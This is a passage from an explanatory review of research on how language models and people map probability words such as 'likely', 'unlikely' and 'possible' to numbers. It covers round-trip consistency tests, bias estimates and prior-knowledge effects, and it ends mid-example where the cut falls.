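A difference is significant at the 5% level if *U* is more than 1.96 × 146 ≈ 287 away from its expected value of 922.5, which corresponds to a rank-biserial correlation of 287/922.5 ≈ 0.31. With 123 model answers instead of 15, a correlation of about 0.14 would be significant. Tang and colleagues would therefore probably have found more than 12 significant differences if they had written more sentences, even if GPT-4 had behaved the same way.

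Another likely reason for the less favourable verdict is that people in the survey saw bare phrases, while the models saw the phrases in sentences. Several of the sentences describe things that usually happen, such as a film festival attracting a large audience or a mountain trail offering breathtaking views at dawn, which may have raised GPT-4's answers. In the other two studies from 2024, people and models answered nearly the same questions, and GPT-4 did better in both. This is consistent with the mismatch having exaggerated the gap, but those studies also used more lenient measures, so their results can't separate the two causes.

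The measured gap also depends on the human benchmark. Petridis and colleagues acknowledge that people's readings may have changed since the studies behind their benchmark, so some of the gap may reflect the benchmark's age. More recent surveys do give different figures. The table adds the typical readings of "likely" and "unlikely" from each source, using medians for the University of Illinois survey and means for the rest.

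| Source of the readings | "Likely" plus "unlikely" |
|---|---|
| Mosteller and Youtz, 20 earlier studies | 85 |
| University of Illinois survey | 90 |
| Petridis and colleagues, 19 models | 95.7 |
| Wintle and colleagues, words alone | 97 |
| Wintle and colleagues, words in sentences | 102 |

When the values for the two words are added together, the models' total is almost 11 points higher than the total of Mosteller and Youtz's averages, but about one point lower than the total from people who rated the bare words for Wintle and colleagues. The individual words may still differ, but the close totals suggest that much of the upward shift for this pair would disappear if the models were compared with Wintle and colleagues' sample, which was larger and more recent than most.

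A fifth study, by Duan and colleagues, measured how often GPT-4o's answers to science questions were right when they contained a given probability phrase, not how GPT-4o interprets the phrase. Answers containing "very likely" were right about 36% of the time, while people's number for the phrase is 85%. Duan and colleagues conclude from this difference that models are not aligned with people, but it doesn't contradict the favourable verdicts, because accuracy and interpretation are different measures.

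### The example of 80% against 65%

Press coverage of the study by Tang and colleagues has reduced it to a single pair of numbers. Kejriwal (2026), a co-author of the study, described the results for a general audience in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*. *Fortune* ran the article under a headline stating that chatbots mean 80% when they say "likely" but humans hear 65%. In the article itself, Kejriwal uses the two figures as an illustration, introducing them with "For example" and writing only that a model "might" use the word that way.

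In the preprint's benchmark, the median human reading of "likely" is 70, and GPT-4's median was 15 points away. Ballon reports that GPT-4 tended to read the word higher than people did, which would put its median at 85. The headline therefore gives the right gap for GPT-4 in that experiment, but both of its figures are 5 points too low.

The headline also generalizes from one 2023 model to chatbots in general. Across the 19 models that Petridis and colleagues tested, the average gap for "likely" and "unlikely" was about 5 points per word, and even that figure depends on the benchmark. Kejriwal also writes that models agree with people on extremes like "impossible" and diverge sharply on words like "maybe", which is hard to check because neither word is among the 17 phrases for which the preprint compares models with people. The headline is about what chatbots mean when they use "likely" themselves,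 but the comparison with people measured how models responded to the word in someone else's sentence.

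## On which probability words do models differ from people, and in which direction?

Models differ from people mainly on words for moderate probabilities, such as "likely", "unlikely" and "possible", and they usually give these words higher numbers than people do. In recent models the gap is a few points for most of these words, but in one test of GPT-4 it was 10 to 15 points for several. The main exception to the upward direction is from another test, where GPT-4, when playing a doctor, gave phrases for less probable events lower numbers than people did.

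### "Possible"

Petridis and colleagues found the largest gap for "possible", at about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The models also disagreed with one another most on this word.

A model's answer for "possible" can be above the human mean without being higher than most people's answers, because human answers form two groups, one near 0 and one near 50. If 74% of people answered 50 and the other 26% answered 0, the mean would be 37, even though nobody had given that number. A model that answered 50 would agree with most of these people and still be 13 points above their mean. The prompt also made 50 an easy choice by defining it as an even chance.

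Kejriwal suggests that models may differ from people because models average over conflicting uses of a word in their training data, while people rely more on context and experience. For "possible", averaging the two human uses should give a number between them, but the models' 51 seems to reflect only one use. Averaging also doesn't explain why models give higher numbers than people for other words, unless writers tend to use these words for higher probabilities than readers take them to mean.

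### "Likely", "unlikely" and their neighbours

GPT-4 tended to give higher numbers than people for both "likely" and "unlikely". The preprint by Tang and colleagues gives the size of these gaps but not their direction, which can be inferred from the rank statistic *U*. The preprint defines *U* as the smaller of two counts of pairs, but a result for ERNIE-4.0, prompted in Chinese, shows that *U* must count the pairs in which the group listed first gave the higher number. ERNIE-4.0's median for "we doubt" was 40 points from the human median of 20, so it must have been 60, since no answer can be below 0. ERNIE-4.0 was listed first in that comparison, and *U* was 1,778 out of 1,845 pairs. In the comparisons with GPT-4, people are listed first, and *U* is only 407.5 for "likely" and 468 for "unlikely".

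The table combines the gaps and their directions with the human medians from the University of Illinois survey.

| Phrase | People | GPT-4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| highly likely | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| likely | 70 | 85 | +15 |
| probable | 70 | 80 | +10 |
| about even | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| unlikely | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| we doubt | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| little chance | 10 | 20 | +10 |

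GPT-4 assigned higher probabilities than people did to both "little chance" and "likely". Its typical answer was 20% for "little chance" and 85% for "likely", compared with 10% and 70% for people.

GPT-4 matched people on "highly likely" but not on "likely", so its medians for the two phrases are only 5 points apart, while the human medians are 20 points apart. Ballon describes the same pattern, with people clearly distinguishing "likely", "very likely" and "probably" and models often giving them overlapping ranges. He also reports that models and people agreed closely on "almost no chance", so they seem to differ less near both ends of the scale.

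The newer models that Petridis and colleagues tested show a similar pattern, with smaller gaps. Their upward shift averaged about 5 points for "likely" and "unlikely", but about 1 point for "very likely" and "very unlikely". The two studies used different prompts and different human data, so the smaller gaps don't show that models have improved since GPT-4.

### Do models overrate negative words more?

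In the study by Petridis and colleagues, models gave higher numbers than the benchmark for both positive and negative probability words. The shift was statistically significant for each polarity (*p* < 0.01), whether or not the prompt asked for an explanation. The abstract reports a "systematic upward bias for negative expressions", with "unlikely" and "improbable" as examples, which could lead readers to conclude that the problem is specific to negative words.

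The evidence that negative words shift more than positive ones is much weaker. Without explanations, the extra shift averaged 2.1 points across the 19 models, with a *p*-value of 0.05 on one test and 0.067 on another. The median was only 0.9 points, so a few models with large extra shifts must have raised the average. When the prompt asked for an explanation, the extra shift was not significant. In the body of the paper, Petridis and colleagues call the asymmetry suggestive rather than established and note that 19 models are too few to detect a small effect reliably.

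There is better evidence that the asymmetry depends on the prompt. When each model was compared with itself, with and without a request for an explanation, the request reduced the difference between negative and positive words in 13 of the 19 models (*p* = 0.006). If a change to the prompt can reduce the difference, the difference is probably not a fixed feature of how models understand negative words.

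Even the significant results need caution. The tests treat the 19 models as independent, although 11 come from one company and probably share much of their training. The tests also treat the human averages as exact, although comparing the models with a different human survey can remove a shift of a few points.

People tend to place positive probability phrases closer to 50% than their negative counterparts. *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities* (Lichtenstein and Newman, 1967) collected numbers for 41 words and phrases from 188 people. "Quite likely" was put at 79%, which is 21 points from 100%, and "quite unlikely" at 11%, which is 11 points from 0%. Reagan and colleagues found the same pattern in a study of 18 expressions, except for those with the word "chance".

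Mosteller and Youtz's halving rule describes this asymmetry well if we measure each word's distance from the nearer end of the scale. "Likely" at 70 is 30 points from 100, so the rule puts "unlikely" half as far from 0, at 15. This fits people's answers better than measuring both distances from 0, which would put "unlikely" at 35.

Petridis and colleagues also cite a 2012 study by Smithson and colleagues, which found that negative wording makes readings less precise whether or not it changes the average. This complicates comparisons for low-probability words. Answers for "unlikely" can fall much further above 20 than below it, so scattered answers tend to pull the human mean above the typical answer. A model slightly above the human mean may therefore be further above the human median.

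### What opposites add up to

Petridis and colleagues call the sum of two opposite readings, minus 100, the complementarity gap:

*D* = reading(word) + reading(opposite) − 100

If "likely" is 80 and "unlikely" is 20, the two words are equally far from 50 and *D* is zero. If "unlikely" is 10 instead, *D* is −10. The table compares the models with the Mosteller and Youtz benchmark. It also includes the values for the medians in the University of Illinois survey, which used "highly" instead of "very".

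| Pair | Models' average | Standard deviation across models | Mosteller and Youtz | Illinois medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| impossible / certain | −0.1 | 1.2 | −2 | – |
| very unlikely / very likely | −4.3 | 2.9 | −7 | −5 |
| improbable / probable | −8.8 | 6.9 | −16 | −20 |
| unlikely / likely | −4.3 | 5.4 | −15 | −10 |

The models treat opposites more like mirror images than people do. People's negative values are what the halving rule predicts. If a positive word is at *p* and its opposite at (100 − *p*)/2, then

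*D* = *p* + (100 − *p*)/2 − 100 = −(100 − *p*)/2

This gives −15 for "likely" at 70 and −7.5 for "very likely" at 85, very close to the benchmark's −15 and −7. Mosteller and Youtz derived the rule from the same studies as the averages, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

Models again differ from one another in ways the averages don't show. For "unlikely" and "likely", the standard deviation is larger than the average gap. If the models' values roughly followed a bell curve, about four of the 19 would have a sum above 100, but hardly any would be as low as people's −15.

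*D* can show that a pair has moved but not which word moved. If Δ₊ is how far the models' reading of the positive word is above people's, and Δ₋ is the same for the negative word, then

*D*(models) − *D*(people) = Δ₊ + Δ₋

For "likely" and "unlikely" the total is 10.7 points. Both words could be 5.35 points too high, or one could be 10.7 points too high and the other right. Errors that cancel out also don't show up in *D*. If people put "likely" at 70 and "unlikely" at 20, and a model puts them at 80 and 10, the model is 10 points off on both words, but *D* is −10 for both people and the model.

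The extra shift for negative words is the difference Δ₋ − Δ₊, which can't be calculated from *D*, but combining the two results gives a rough estimate for each word. The shifts for "likely", "unlikely", "probable" and "improbable" average 4.5 points. If the extra 2.1 points for negative words apply to these four, "unlikely" and "improbable" are about 5.5 points above the benchmark, and "likely" and "probable" are about 3.4 points above it.

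These figures depend on small details of the benchmark. In Mosteller and Youtz's abstract, "certain" is 95 and "impossible" is 1, so *D* is −4 rather than the −2 that Petridis and colleagues report for people. A difference of two points hardly matters for "unlikely" and "likely", but it is as large as the whole extra shift for negative words.

A negative *D* is not a reasoning error, because "rain is likely" and "rain is unlikely" are two different forecasts, and their numbers need not add up to 100. The chance of rain and the chance of no rain on the same day must add up to 100, and Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 followed this rule almost perfectly in its probability judgments. Petridis and colleagues compare their sums below 100 for opposite words to a known effect in which people judge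 an event more probable when a description breaks it into parts, but that effect makes the parts add up to too much.

### The compression of human readings

In Maloney and colleagues' coordination game, people's readings of the phrases were closer together than GPT-4's. When GPT-4 put two phrases 10 points apart, the median person put them a little over 8 points apart, based on the fitted lines for both roles.

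They suggest a link to a well-known distortion in how people handle probabilities, but they didn't test it. They are also puzzled that training didn't rescale GPT-4's answers, a simple correction that would presumably bring them closer to people's.

If human readings stay closer to the middle than GPT-4's, GPT-4 should give higher numbers than people for probable events and lower numbers for improbable ones. In the other two studies, the models gave higher numbers than people for both.

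The fitted lines show that the conflict arises almost entirely in the medical role. The median person and GPT-4 agree where a line gives back the number that went in:

investment: 1.59/(1 − 0.833) ≈ 10

medical: 11.35/(1 − 0.825) ≈ 65

GPT-4 gave higher numbers than people above these points and lower numbers below them. As a consultant, it gave higher numbers than people for nearly the whole scale, which fits the upward shift. As a doctor, it gave lower numbers than people for everything it put below about 65. Where GPT-4 answered 20, the median person's answer is about 18 on the investment line and 28 on the medical line.

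A change between generations of models can't fully explain the conflict. Tang and colleagues also tested a 2023 version of GPT-4, and it put "unlikely", "we doubt" and "little chance" 10 points higher than people did. So the same generation of GPT-4 gave low-probability words higher numbers than people did in one experiment and lower numbers in another.

The age of the benchmark doesn't explain this either, though it may account for some of the upward shift. Tang and colleagues used a survey from 2019, and GPT-4's readings were still too high. Using that survey instead of the old averages shrinks the difference in *D* between models and people from about 11 points to 6 for "unlikely" and "likely", but increases it from about 7 points to 11 for "improbable" and "probable". Part of this may come from comparing medians with means. Mosteller and Youtz reviewed studies in which meanings had stayed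 stable over 20 years, and the University of Illinois page concludes that they have changed very little since the 1950s, so there is no strong reason to expect a large drift.

Context is a better candidate, because the direction of the gap changed between the consultant and the doctor. But Maloney and colleagues found only a small difference when they compared the two groups of people directly. Their fitted line maps a medical reading of 28 to an investment reading of about 25, a change of 3 points rather than 10, and neither its slope nor its intercept showed a significant difference between the roles. A caption in the preprint describes the medical readings as lower, which contradicts the line. GPT-4's answers also changed little between the roles, apart from its two outliers. Context may have contributed to the conflict, but these figures don't show that it caused all of it.

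Some of the compression may come from measuring it by the slope of a fitted line, which equals the correlation between the two sets of readings multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations. If people's and GPT-4's readings were equally spread out but had a correlation of 0.83, the slope would be 0.83 without any compression. GPT-4's four extra runs of the medical version agreed well with the first, apart from "not certain", so chance variation between runs is probably not the main cause. But the line would also flatten if GPT-4 consistently read some phrases a little higher than people do and others a little lower.

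A slope that is too flat distorts the ends of the scale more than the middle. When GPT-4 answered 50, the lines place its answer about 7 points above the median person's if it was answering as a consultant and 3 points below if it was answering as a doctor. So near the middle, the medical result is only a small exception to the upward shift.

The choice of phrases probably matters too. Only six of the 11 words that Petridis and colleagues tested were among the 23 phrases in the coordination game, and "unlikely" was the only negative word among those six. The low end of the game's list is mostly phrases such as "never", "very rare", "almost never" and "small chance". A line through all 23 phrases can therefore put GPT-4 below people at the low end even if GPT-4 gives "unlikely" a higher probability than people do.

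### What the upward shift means for a reader

Petridis and colleagues argue that the shift would lead people to underestimate the probabilities that models express in words. If a model uses "unlikely" for a higher probability than a patient takes it to mean, "side effects are unlikely" will make her too reassured and "recovery is unlikely" will make her too pessimistic. They attribute the shift to the word itself, regardless of whether the event is good or bad. But they tested the words without events, so they couldn't check whether the number a model gives for a word changes with the event.

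The argument also assumes that models use a word for the same probability when writing as when reading. If a model reads "unlikely" as 25% but writes it only for events it gives a 10% chance, a patient who takes the word to mean 20% will overestimate the risk.

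## Do models use probability words the same way they read them?

When a chatbot tells a patient that side effects are "unlikely", it is turning an estimate into a word, the reverse of turning a word into a number. Most large models are fairly consistent between the two directions when a prompt gives them just a number, but several small ones are not. Even when a model is consistent, it is hard to know what probability its "unlikely" stands for.

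People are fairly consistent too. Reagan and colleagues asked people which numbers fit each of 18 expressions, and also which expressions fit each multiple of 5% from 5% to 95%. The results agreed closely. However, *Qualitative Propagation and Scenario-based Explanation of Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013), citing a 1986 study by Wallsten and colleagues, reports that people interpret other people's phrases somewhat differently from how they say they use them, and with a wider range of numbers. They seem to allow for differences between speakers.

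### The round trip

Petridis and colleagues asked each of their 19 models to turn a number into a word and then, in a separate query, to turn that word back into a number. This resembles the coordination game of Maloney and colleagues, with one model playing both roles.

They drew 30 whole numbers at random from 0 to 100, which gave 26 different numbers because some repeated. For each draw, they explained the two ends of the scale to the model and asked for the word or short phrase that best describes that probability. In a new query, they gave the model its own phrase without the original number and asked what probability it represents. They ran both steps five times for each draw, so each model converted a number to a phrase and back 150 times.

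If *xᵢ* is the starting number of round trip *i* and *x̂ᵢ* is the number that comes back, the mean round-trip error is

(1/150) Σᵢ |*xᵢ* − *x̂ᵢ*|

Suppose the starting number is 23. In four of the five repeats, the model answers "unlikely" and, in the second query, puts "unlikely" at 20, an error of 3. In the fifth, it answers "improbable" and puts that at 10, an error of 13. The average error for 23 is (4 × 3 + 13)/5 = 5.

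### How large an error is large?

A model that ignores the starting number and always answers 50 has an expected error of 25, because the distance between 50 and a random point on the scale is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50. Any useful model should do better. With only 30 draws, however, the average distance from 50 has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so an always-50 model could easily score 22 or 28.

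The second yardstick allows for a limited vocabulary. A model that only ever comes back with *k* different numbers can't recover every starting number exactly. It does best if it divides the scale into *k* equal bands, each 100/*k* wide, and always returns the middle of the right band. The distance from the middle then varies evenly between 0 and 50/*k*, and its average is

(50/*k*)/2 = 25/*k*

With four different numbers, for example, the smallest possible average error is 6.25.

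The table gives the results for seven of the models.

| Model | Different numbers returned (*k*) | 25/*k* | Mean round-trip error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 4.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.78 | 5.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 6.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.79 | 15.02 |
| Gemma4 8B | 20 | 1.25 | 20.69 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.50 | 26.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.12 | 27.01 |

In their main text, Petridis and colleagues treat any error above 25/*k* as genuine inconsistency, but they add in the appendix that it can also come from badly spaced numbers. This matters because probability words crowd towards the ends of the scale. A perfectly consistent model that always chose the nearest of the nine numbers 0, 5, 10, 20, 50, 80, 90, 95 and 100 would still have an average error of 5.25. GPT-5.4 also returned nine numbers and scored 5.02, so it may be almost perfectly consistent.

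The test can also overstate a model's consistency, because the prompt doesn't rule out phrases such as "about one in four" that nearly give the number. A model that answers this way can score well without using ordinary probability words consistently.

### Which models fail, and does size help?

Four of the 19 models scored above 25: GPT-5.4 nano, Mistral-7B, Llama 3 (8B) and Qwen-14B. None scored above 28, and the number of draws was small, so these four may be no worse than a model that always answers 50.

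A permutation test checks whether a model's answers depended on the starting numbers. Petridis and colleagues randomly re-paired each model's 150 final numbers with the starting numbers 5,000 times and counted how often the shuffled error was as low as the real one. For Mistral-7B this happened in about 10% of the shuffles, so its round trips are not distinguishable from chance. For GPT-5.4 nano, which had nearly the same error, it happened in fewer than 0.01%. Answers scattered evenly over the scale, with no link to the starting number, would miss by 33.3 on average, so a model can do worse than always saying 50 and still beat chance.

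GPT-5.4 nano seems to go wrong mainly when it turns the word back into a number. It chose words about as consistently as most of the other models, but it had already confused the direction of the scale when Petridis and colleagues asked it to explain its reading of "impossible". Gemma4 8B had trouble with choosing the words instead. When it saw the same number five times, it typically used about three different phrases, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 nearly always repeated the same one. Varied wording need not cause errors, since a model can turn two phrases into the same number, and Gemma4 8B still did better than a strategy of always answering 50.

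Within a family of models, the larger versions are usually more consistent. GPT-5.4 had an error of 5.02, against 8.98 for its mini version and 26.77 for nano. The error fell from 20.69 to 7.61 between the 8B and 26B versions of Gemma4, and from 12.81 to 7.05 between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models, was also the least consistent, though Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better than the larger Opus 4.5, at 6.02. Newer releases of the full-size GPT-5 model did not improve steadily, with errors of 4.63 for GPT-5, 7.15 for GPT-5.2 and 4.49 for GPT-5.5.

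Comparing models within a family removes some, but not all, differences in design and training. Petridis and colleagues compared only two or three sizes per family, so they don't claim to have established an effect of size. The pattern across sizes is still clearer than it is for agreement with people, where a larger model often did no better than a smaller one.

People can still misunderstand a model that writes and reads probability words the same way. If a model writes "likely" only for 85% and reads it as 85%, its round-trip error is zero, but a person who takes the word to mean 70% is 15 points off.

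### Choosing words for data

A model often has to work out a probability before it can describe it. Tang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on this task in their 2024 preprint. One prompt listed the heights of 20 specimens and asked GPT-4 to complete a sentence about whether the next specimen's height would be below 99. It could choose from five phrases, from "is almost certainly" to "is almost certainly not". Other prompts offered three phrases, used test scores or sound levels, or asked about other ranges.

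Twelve of the 20 heights are below 99, which is 60%. The researchers assigned "maybe" to the range from 41% to 61%, so "maybe" was the right answer under what they called empirical consistency. Their other three measures compared answers with one another:

- Pair-wise consistency required matching opposites for "below 99" and "above 99", such as "likely" and "unlikely", or "maybe" for both.
- Monotonicity consistency required the words to move in the right direction, or stay the same, as the range in question grew or shrank over five steps.
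- Empirical monotonicity consistency compared two neighbouring steps and required the words to rise, fall or stay the same exactly when the correct words did.

GPT-4 did better than random choice on all four measures. It was nearly perfect on monotonicity consistency, but only because it often gave the same word at every step, which counts as consistent on that measure. Telling it to compute the probability first improved only empirical consistency.

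No model could have scored perfectly on every measure. Eight of the 20 heights (40%) are above 99, and 40% is in the researchers' range for "unlikely". Empirical consistency therefore required "maybe" for "below 99" and "unlikely" for "above 99", but that pair of answers was wrong under pair-wise consistency.

A newer experiment separates word choice from arithmetic. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) gave nine models simulated forecasts on topics such as floods, cancer and restaurant quality. Each forecast consisted of 100 probability estimates clustered around one of ten values from 5% to 95%. The models had to describe each forecast with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain".

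GPT-5.4 chose the same phrase every time for a given value, whatever the subject or temperature, and its phrases rose almost perfectly in step with the probabilities. Most of the other models, nearly all of them small, did much worse, and five of the nine never used at least one of the phrases. Stating the central value in the prompt didn't help any of them, so Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble choosing the words, not summarising the data.

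They also compared each choice with the midpoint of the range that expert scales give for the phrase. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 points on average, and the other models by 24 to 41. A model that always chose "about as likely as not" would be off by an average of 25 points over these ten values, if the midpoint for that phrase is 50%. So most of the small models did about as badly as a model that ignored the forecasts, or worse.

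### What a model's "unlikely" tells a reader

Whether people underestimate the probability behind a model's "unlikely", as Petridis and colleagues infer, depends on three numbers: the person's reading of the word (*h*), the model's reading (*r*) and the average probability at which the model writes it (*w*). The person's error is

*h* − *w* = (*h* − *r*) + (*r* − *w*)

The upward shift in models' readings makes the first bracket negative, at about −5.5 points for "unlikely". The inference holds fully only if the second bracket is zero.

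A model's writing and reading of a word could differ by enough to cancel the shift and still fit the round-trip results. Suppose a model reads "unlikely" as 25% but writes it equally often for 15%, 20% and 25%. Those average 20%, so a person who reads the word as 20% is right on average. The round-trip errors are 10, 5 and 0 points, which average 5, almost exactly GPT-5.4's score. Testing the inference would require knowing, for each word, whether the number that comes back tends to be higher or lower than the starting number. The published errors ignore direction and combine all of a model's words.

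The forecasts experiment did record direction, and its result was the opposite. On average, all nine models chose phrases that the expert scales attach to higher probabilities than the true ones, so someone who read the phrases by those scales would overestimate the probability, though by only about 1 point for GPT-5.4. It therefore isn't safe to assume that readers will underestimate what models mean. The inference could still hold for "unlikely", because the averages cover all seven phrases and members of the public don't read them exactly as the expert scales define them.

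The direction of the mismatch may also differ from word to word. Duan and colleagues report that models often use "possible" for answers that are much less uncertain than the word suggests to people, so a reader would trust those answers too little. This is the opposite of their result for GPT-4o's "very likely". Both results are based on how often the answers were right, so they are only indirect evidence of what the words mean to a model.

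A model may also use the same word at different levels of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied how 13 models used hedges, such as "I think" or "it is likely that", when answering 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by having it answer the same question several more times and taking the share of answers that didn't contradict the sentence. If eight of ten further answers don't contradict it, the confidence is 80%. For each hedge, they averaged the confidence over all the sentences that contained it.

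Within one set of questions, the average confidence for a hedge predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with that hedge to within 8 to 16 points, depending on the model. On a different set of questions, the error was larger for every model, and for GPT-5 it rose from 11 points to 26. The order of the hedges looked more stable, largely because of the contrast between sentences with a hedge and sentences without one. When Liu and Cohan left out the sentences without a hedge, the average correlation between the orders on different sets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

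Agreement between repeated answers is an imperfect measure of confidence, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time. It also measures a model's confidence in its own answers, which may behave differently from its forecasts of events such as side effects. If the probability behind "unlikely" also changes with the kind of question a patient asks, no single correction would tell her what the word means.

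## Does a model's own belief about a statement change how it reads the speaker's words?

Someone who reads that Sonia believes rain is unlikely today may have seen the forecast and be sure that it will rain. That knowledge shouldn't change their estimate of how probable Sonia thinks rain is. If it does, psychologists would call this a failure of theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes. The change in the estimate is a prior-knowledge effect.

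Language models from 2024 showed this effect more strongly than people did. A model's "belief" here means only the answer it gives when asked whether the statement is true.

### True and false trivia

The main evidence comes from the second experiment by Belem and colleagues. Their first experiment used statements that an outsider couldn't check. For the second, they took 30 easy quiz questions on geography, art, history and science and turned each into one true and one false statement, such as that Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa and that Tintoretto did. They combined these 60 statements with the same 14 phrases and asked the same ten models and 89 new participants how likely the speaker thought each statement was.

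The design only works if the models can identify which statements are true. Belem and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4, GPT-4o, ChatGPT and Gemini directly whether each statement was true, seven times per statement, and taking the most common answer. The models got 90–100% of the true statements right and 83–97% of the false ones. Their mistakes should make the effect look slightly smaller than it is, because the analysis groups answers by whether the statement is true rather than whether the model believes it.

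The table shows how closely the answers matched the human benchmark from the first experiment, and how much the match changed compared with the uncheckable statements.

| Who answered | Proportional agreement (%) | Change | Mean absolute error (points) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22.1 | −2.3 | 3.8 | −0.8 |
| Gemini | 21.3 | −4.1 | 7.2 | +3.1 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 18.9 | −4.7 | 13.7 | +8.2 |
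| Mixtral 8x22B | 18.6 | −3.2 | 9.8 | +2.6 |
| Average individual | 16.7 | −0.9 | 9.4 | +0.4 |
| ChatGPT | 15.3 | −4.4 | 8.6 | +1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 15.2 | −3.7 | 7.1 | +1.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 15.2 | −6.6 | 12.2 | +6.4 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 10.1 | −7.7 | 16.6 | +4.6 |
| OLMo (7B) | 7.6 | −3.5 | 33.7 | +12.3 |
| Gemma (2B) | 5.3 | −2.8 | 25.1 | +4.9 |

Every model agreed with the benchmark less on the trivia than on the uncheckable statements. The average drop was 4.3 points, compared with 0.9 for people. Seven models agreed with the benchmark better than the average individual did on the uncheckable statements, but only four of them still did on the trivia.

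The measure exaggerates this contrast somewhat. If a model nearly always gives the most common human answer, any change in its answer lowers its agreement, while the same change lowers agreement less for a person whose answers are already scattered. The mean error can hide the effect, because readings that are too high for true statements and too low for false ones cancel out. GPT-4's mean error fell even though its agreement got worse.

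Directly comparing true and false statements avoids both problems. Belem and colleagues did this for the six models with the highest agreement, and report that the average reading was 7.0 points lower for false statements. The gap was much smaller for people.

The human gap may be an underestimate. To remove careless answers, Belem and colleagues excluded anyone whose numbers barely followed the usual order of the phrases. This check would also have excluded a participant who ignored Sonia and answered 100 for every true statement and 0 for every false one. It removed ten people from the trivia experiment but only five from the earlier one. If the five extra people had all answered this way, including them would have raised the average human gap by about 5 points. However, limiting the analysis to the six best models also left out some models that had trouble with the task.

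### Other statements and settings

Belem and colleagues repeated the test with 400 statements from school science questions, again half true and half false. Every model except Gemma (2B) gave clearly higher numbers for true statements, with gaps from 5.87 points for OLMo (7B) to 17.26 for Llama 3 (70B). Gemma (2B) had already failed to give higher numbers for more confident phrases, so its result probably doesn't mean that it separates Sonia's belief from its own. No new participants read the science statements, so the human gap in this comparison comes from the trivia statements.

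The effect also remained at temperature 1, where the gap was 11.4 points for GPT-4o, 11.7 for GPT-4 and 27.9 for ChatGPT. Belem and colleagues calculated these figures from the probabilities of the 20 most likely next tokens, which they could obtain only for OpenAI's models. They put the probability of any token that wasn't a number in a separate bin labelled −1. If they included the −1 as an answer in their averages, the average would be too low for a model that often starts its reply with a word. This might explain why GPT-4o's average dropped by about 20 points at temperature 1, and it could also have distorted GPT-4o's gap.

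These results raise a question about the 7.0 points. Belem and colleagues describe the gaps on the science statements as smaller than the original ones, but this can't be true of the six best models if their original average was 7.0. Llama 3 (70B) was one of the six, and the other five all had gaps of at least 5.87 points on the science statements, so the six averaged at least

(17.26 + 5 × 5.87)/6 ≈ 7.8

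They also describe the effect as weaker at temperature 1 than at temperature 0, although all three gaps at temperature 1 are well above 7.0. Either both descriptions are wrong or the 7.0 is too low. The direction of the effect isn't in doubt, since it appears in both sets of statements and at both temperatures, but its average size is less certain than the decimal place suggests.

### Why "possible" moves most

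If models simply mixed their own belief into every answer, the effect would be equally large for every phrase. Suppose that a model reads Sonia's phrase as *s* when it has no view of the statement, and gives its own belief *b* a weight of *w*:

reading = (1 − *w*)*s* + *wb*

If the model believes the true statements (*b* = 100) and not the false ones (*b* = 0), its readings of any given phrase differ by 100*w* points between the two. At a weight of 0.07, the gap is 7 points. "Likely" at 70 becomes 72.1 for a true statement and 65.1 for a false one, and "unlikely" at 20 becomes 25.6 and 18.6.

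Belem and colleagues found that the models' gaps were larger for positive phrases such as "likely" than for their negative counterparts. One possible reason is that disbelief can lower a reading of 70 much further than a reading of 20. For this to explain the difference, disbelief would have to affect the models more than belief does, since belief has plenty of room to raise the reading of "unlikely".

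The difference between "possible" and "uncertain" is much larger. Belem and colleagues give a gap of 49.5 points for "possible", while most models were close to 5.7 points for "uncertain". They don't specify whether 49.5 is an average over the models or the gap of a single one. If it is an average, and the overall figure of 7.0 is right, the other 13 phrases would average only

(14 × 7.0 − 49.5)/13 ≈ 3.7

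That would make "uncertain" more sensitive than the typical remaining phrase, although the paper presents it as an example of a small gap. So the 49.5 figure may well come from one model, perhaps ChatGPT, which had the largest gaps.

The agreement scores for each phrase also support the contrast, and they don't depend on that number. GPT-4's agreement with people on "possible" fell from 15.4% on the uncheckable statements to 10.2% on the trivia. On "uncertain" it hardly changed, from 35.1% to 34.2%, and on "almost certain" it stayed at 60.6%.

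The ambiguity of "possible" probably explains much of this. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* reports that people have interpreted and used the word for probabilities from 17% to 89%. A model that must give one number may take Sonia's "possible" to mean merely "not impossible" when the statement is false and something stronger when it is true. Switching between the two common human answers, near 0 and near 50, would alone produce a gap of about 50 points. Such switching is less likely with "uncertain", because people agree much more closely that it means about 50.

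Some of the effect could be reasonable. Most adults know who painted the Mona Lisa, so a speaker who calls it "possible" that Leonardo did is probably closer to believing it than a speaker who says the same of Tintoretto. A reader can use this common knowledge to interpret a vague word more precisely without mistaking their own belief for the speaker's. But people could draw the same inference, and their answers changed much less than the models' did.

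### Two headlines from one word

The effect can also appear when a model rewrites someone else's claim. In June 2024, Belem and colleagues gave ChatGPT two short passages about a year-long study and asked it to write a headline for each. The scientists in one passage believed it "probable" that human activities are the main driver of climate change, while those in the other believed it "probable" that early vaccination increases the chances of autism.

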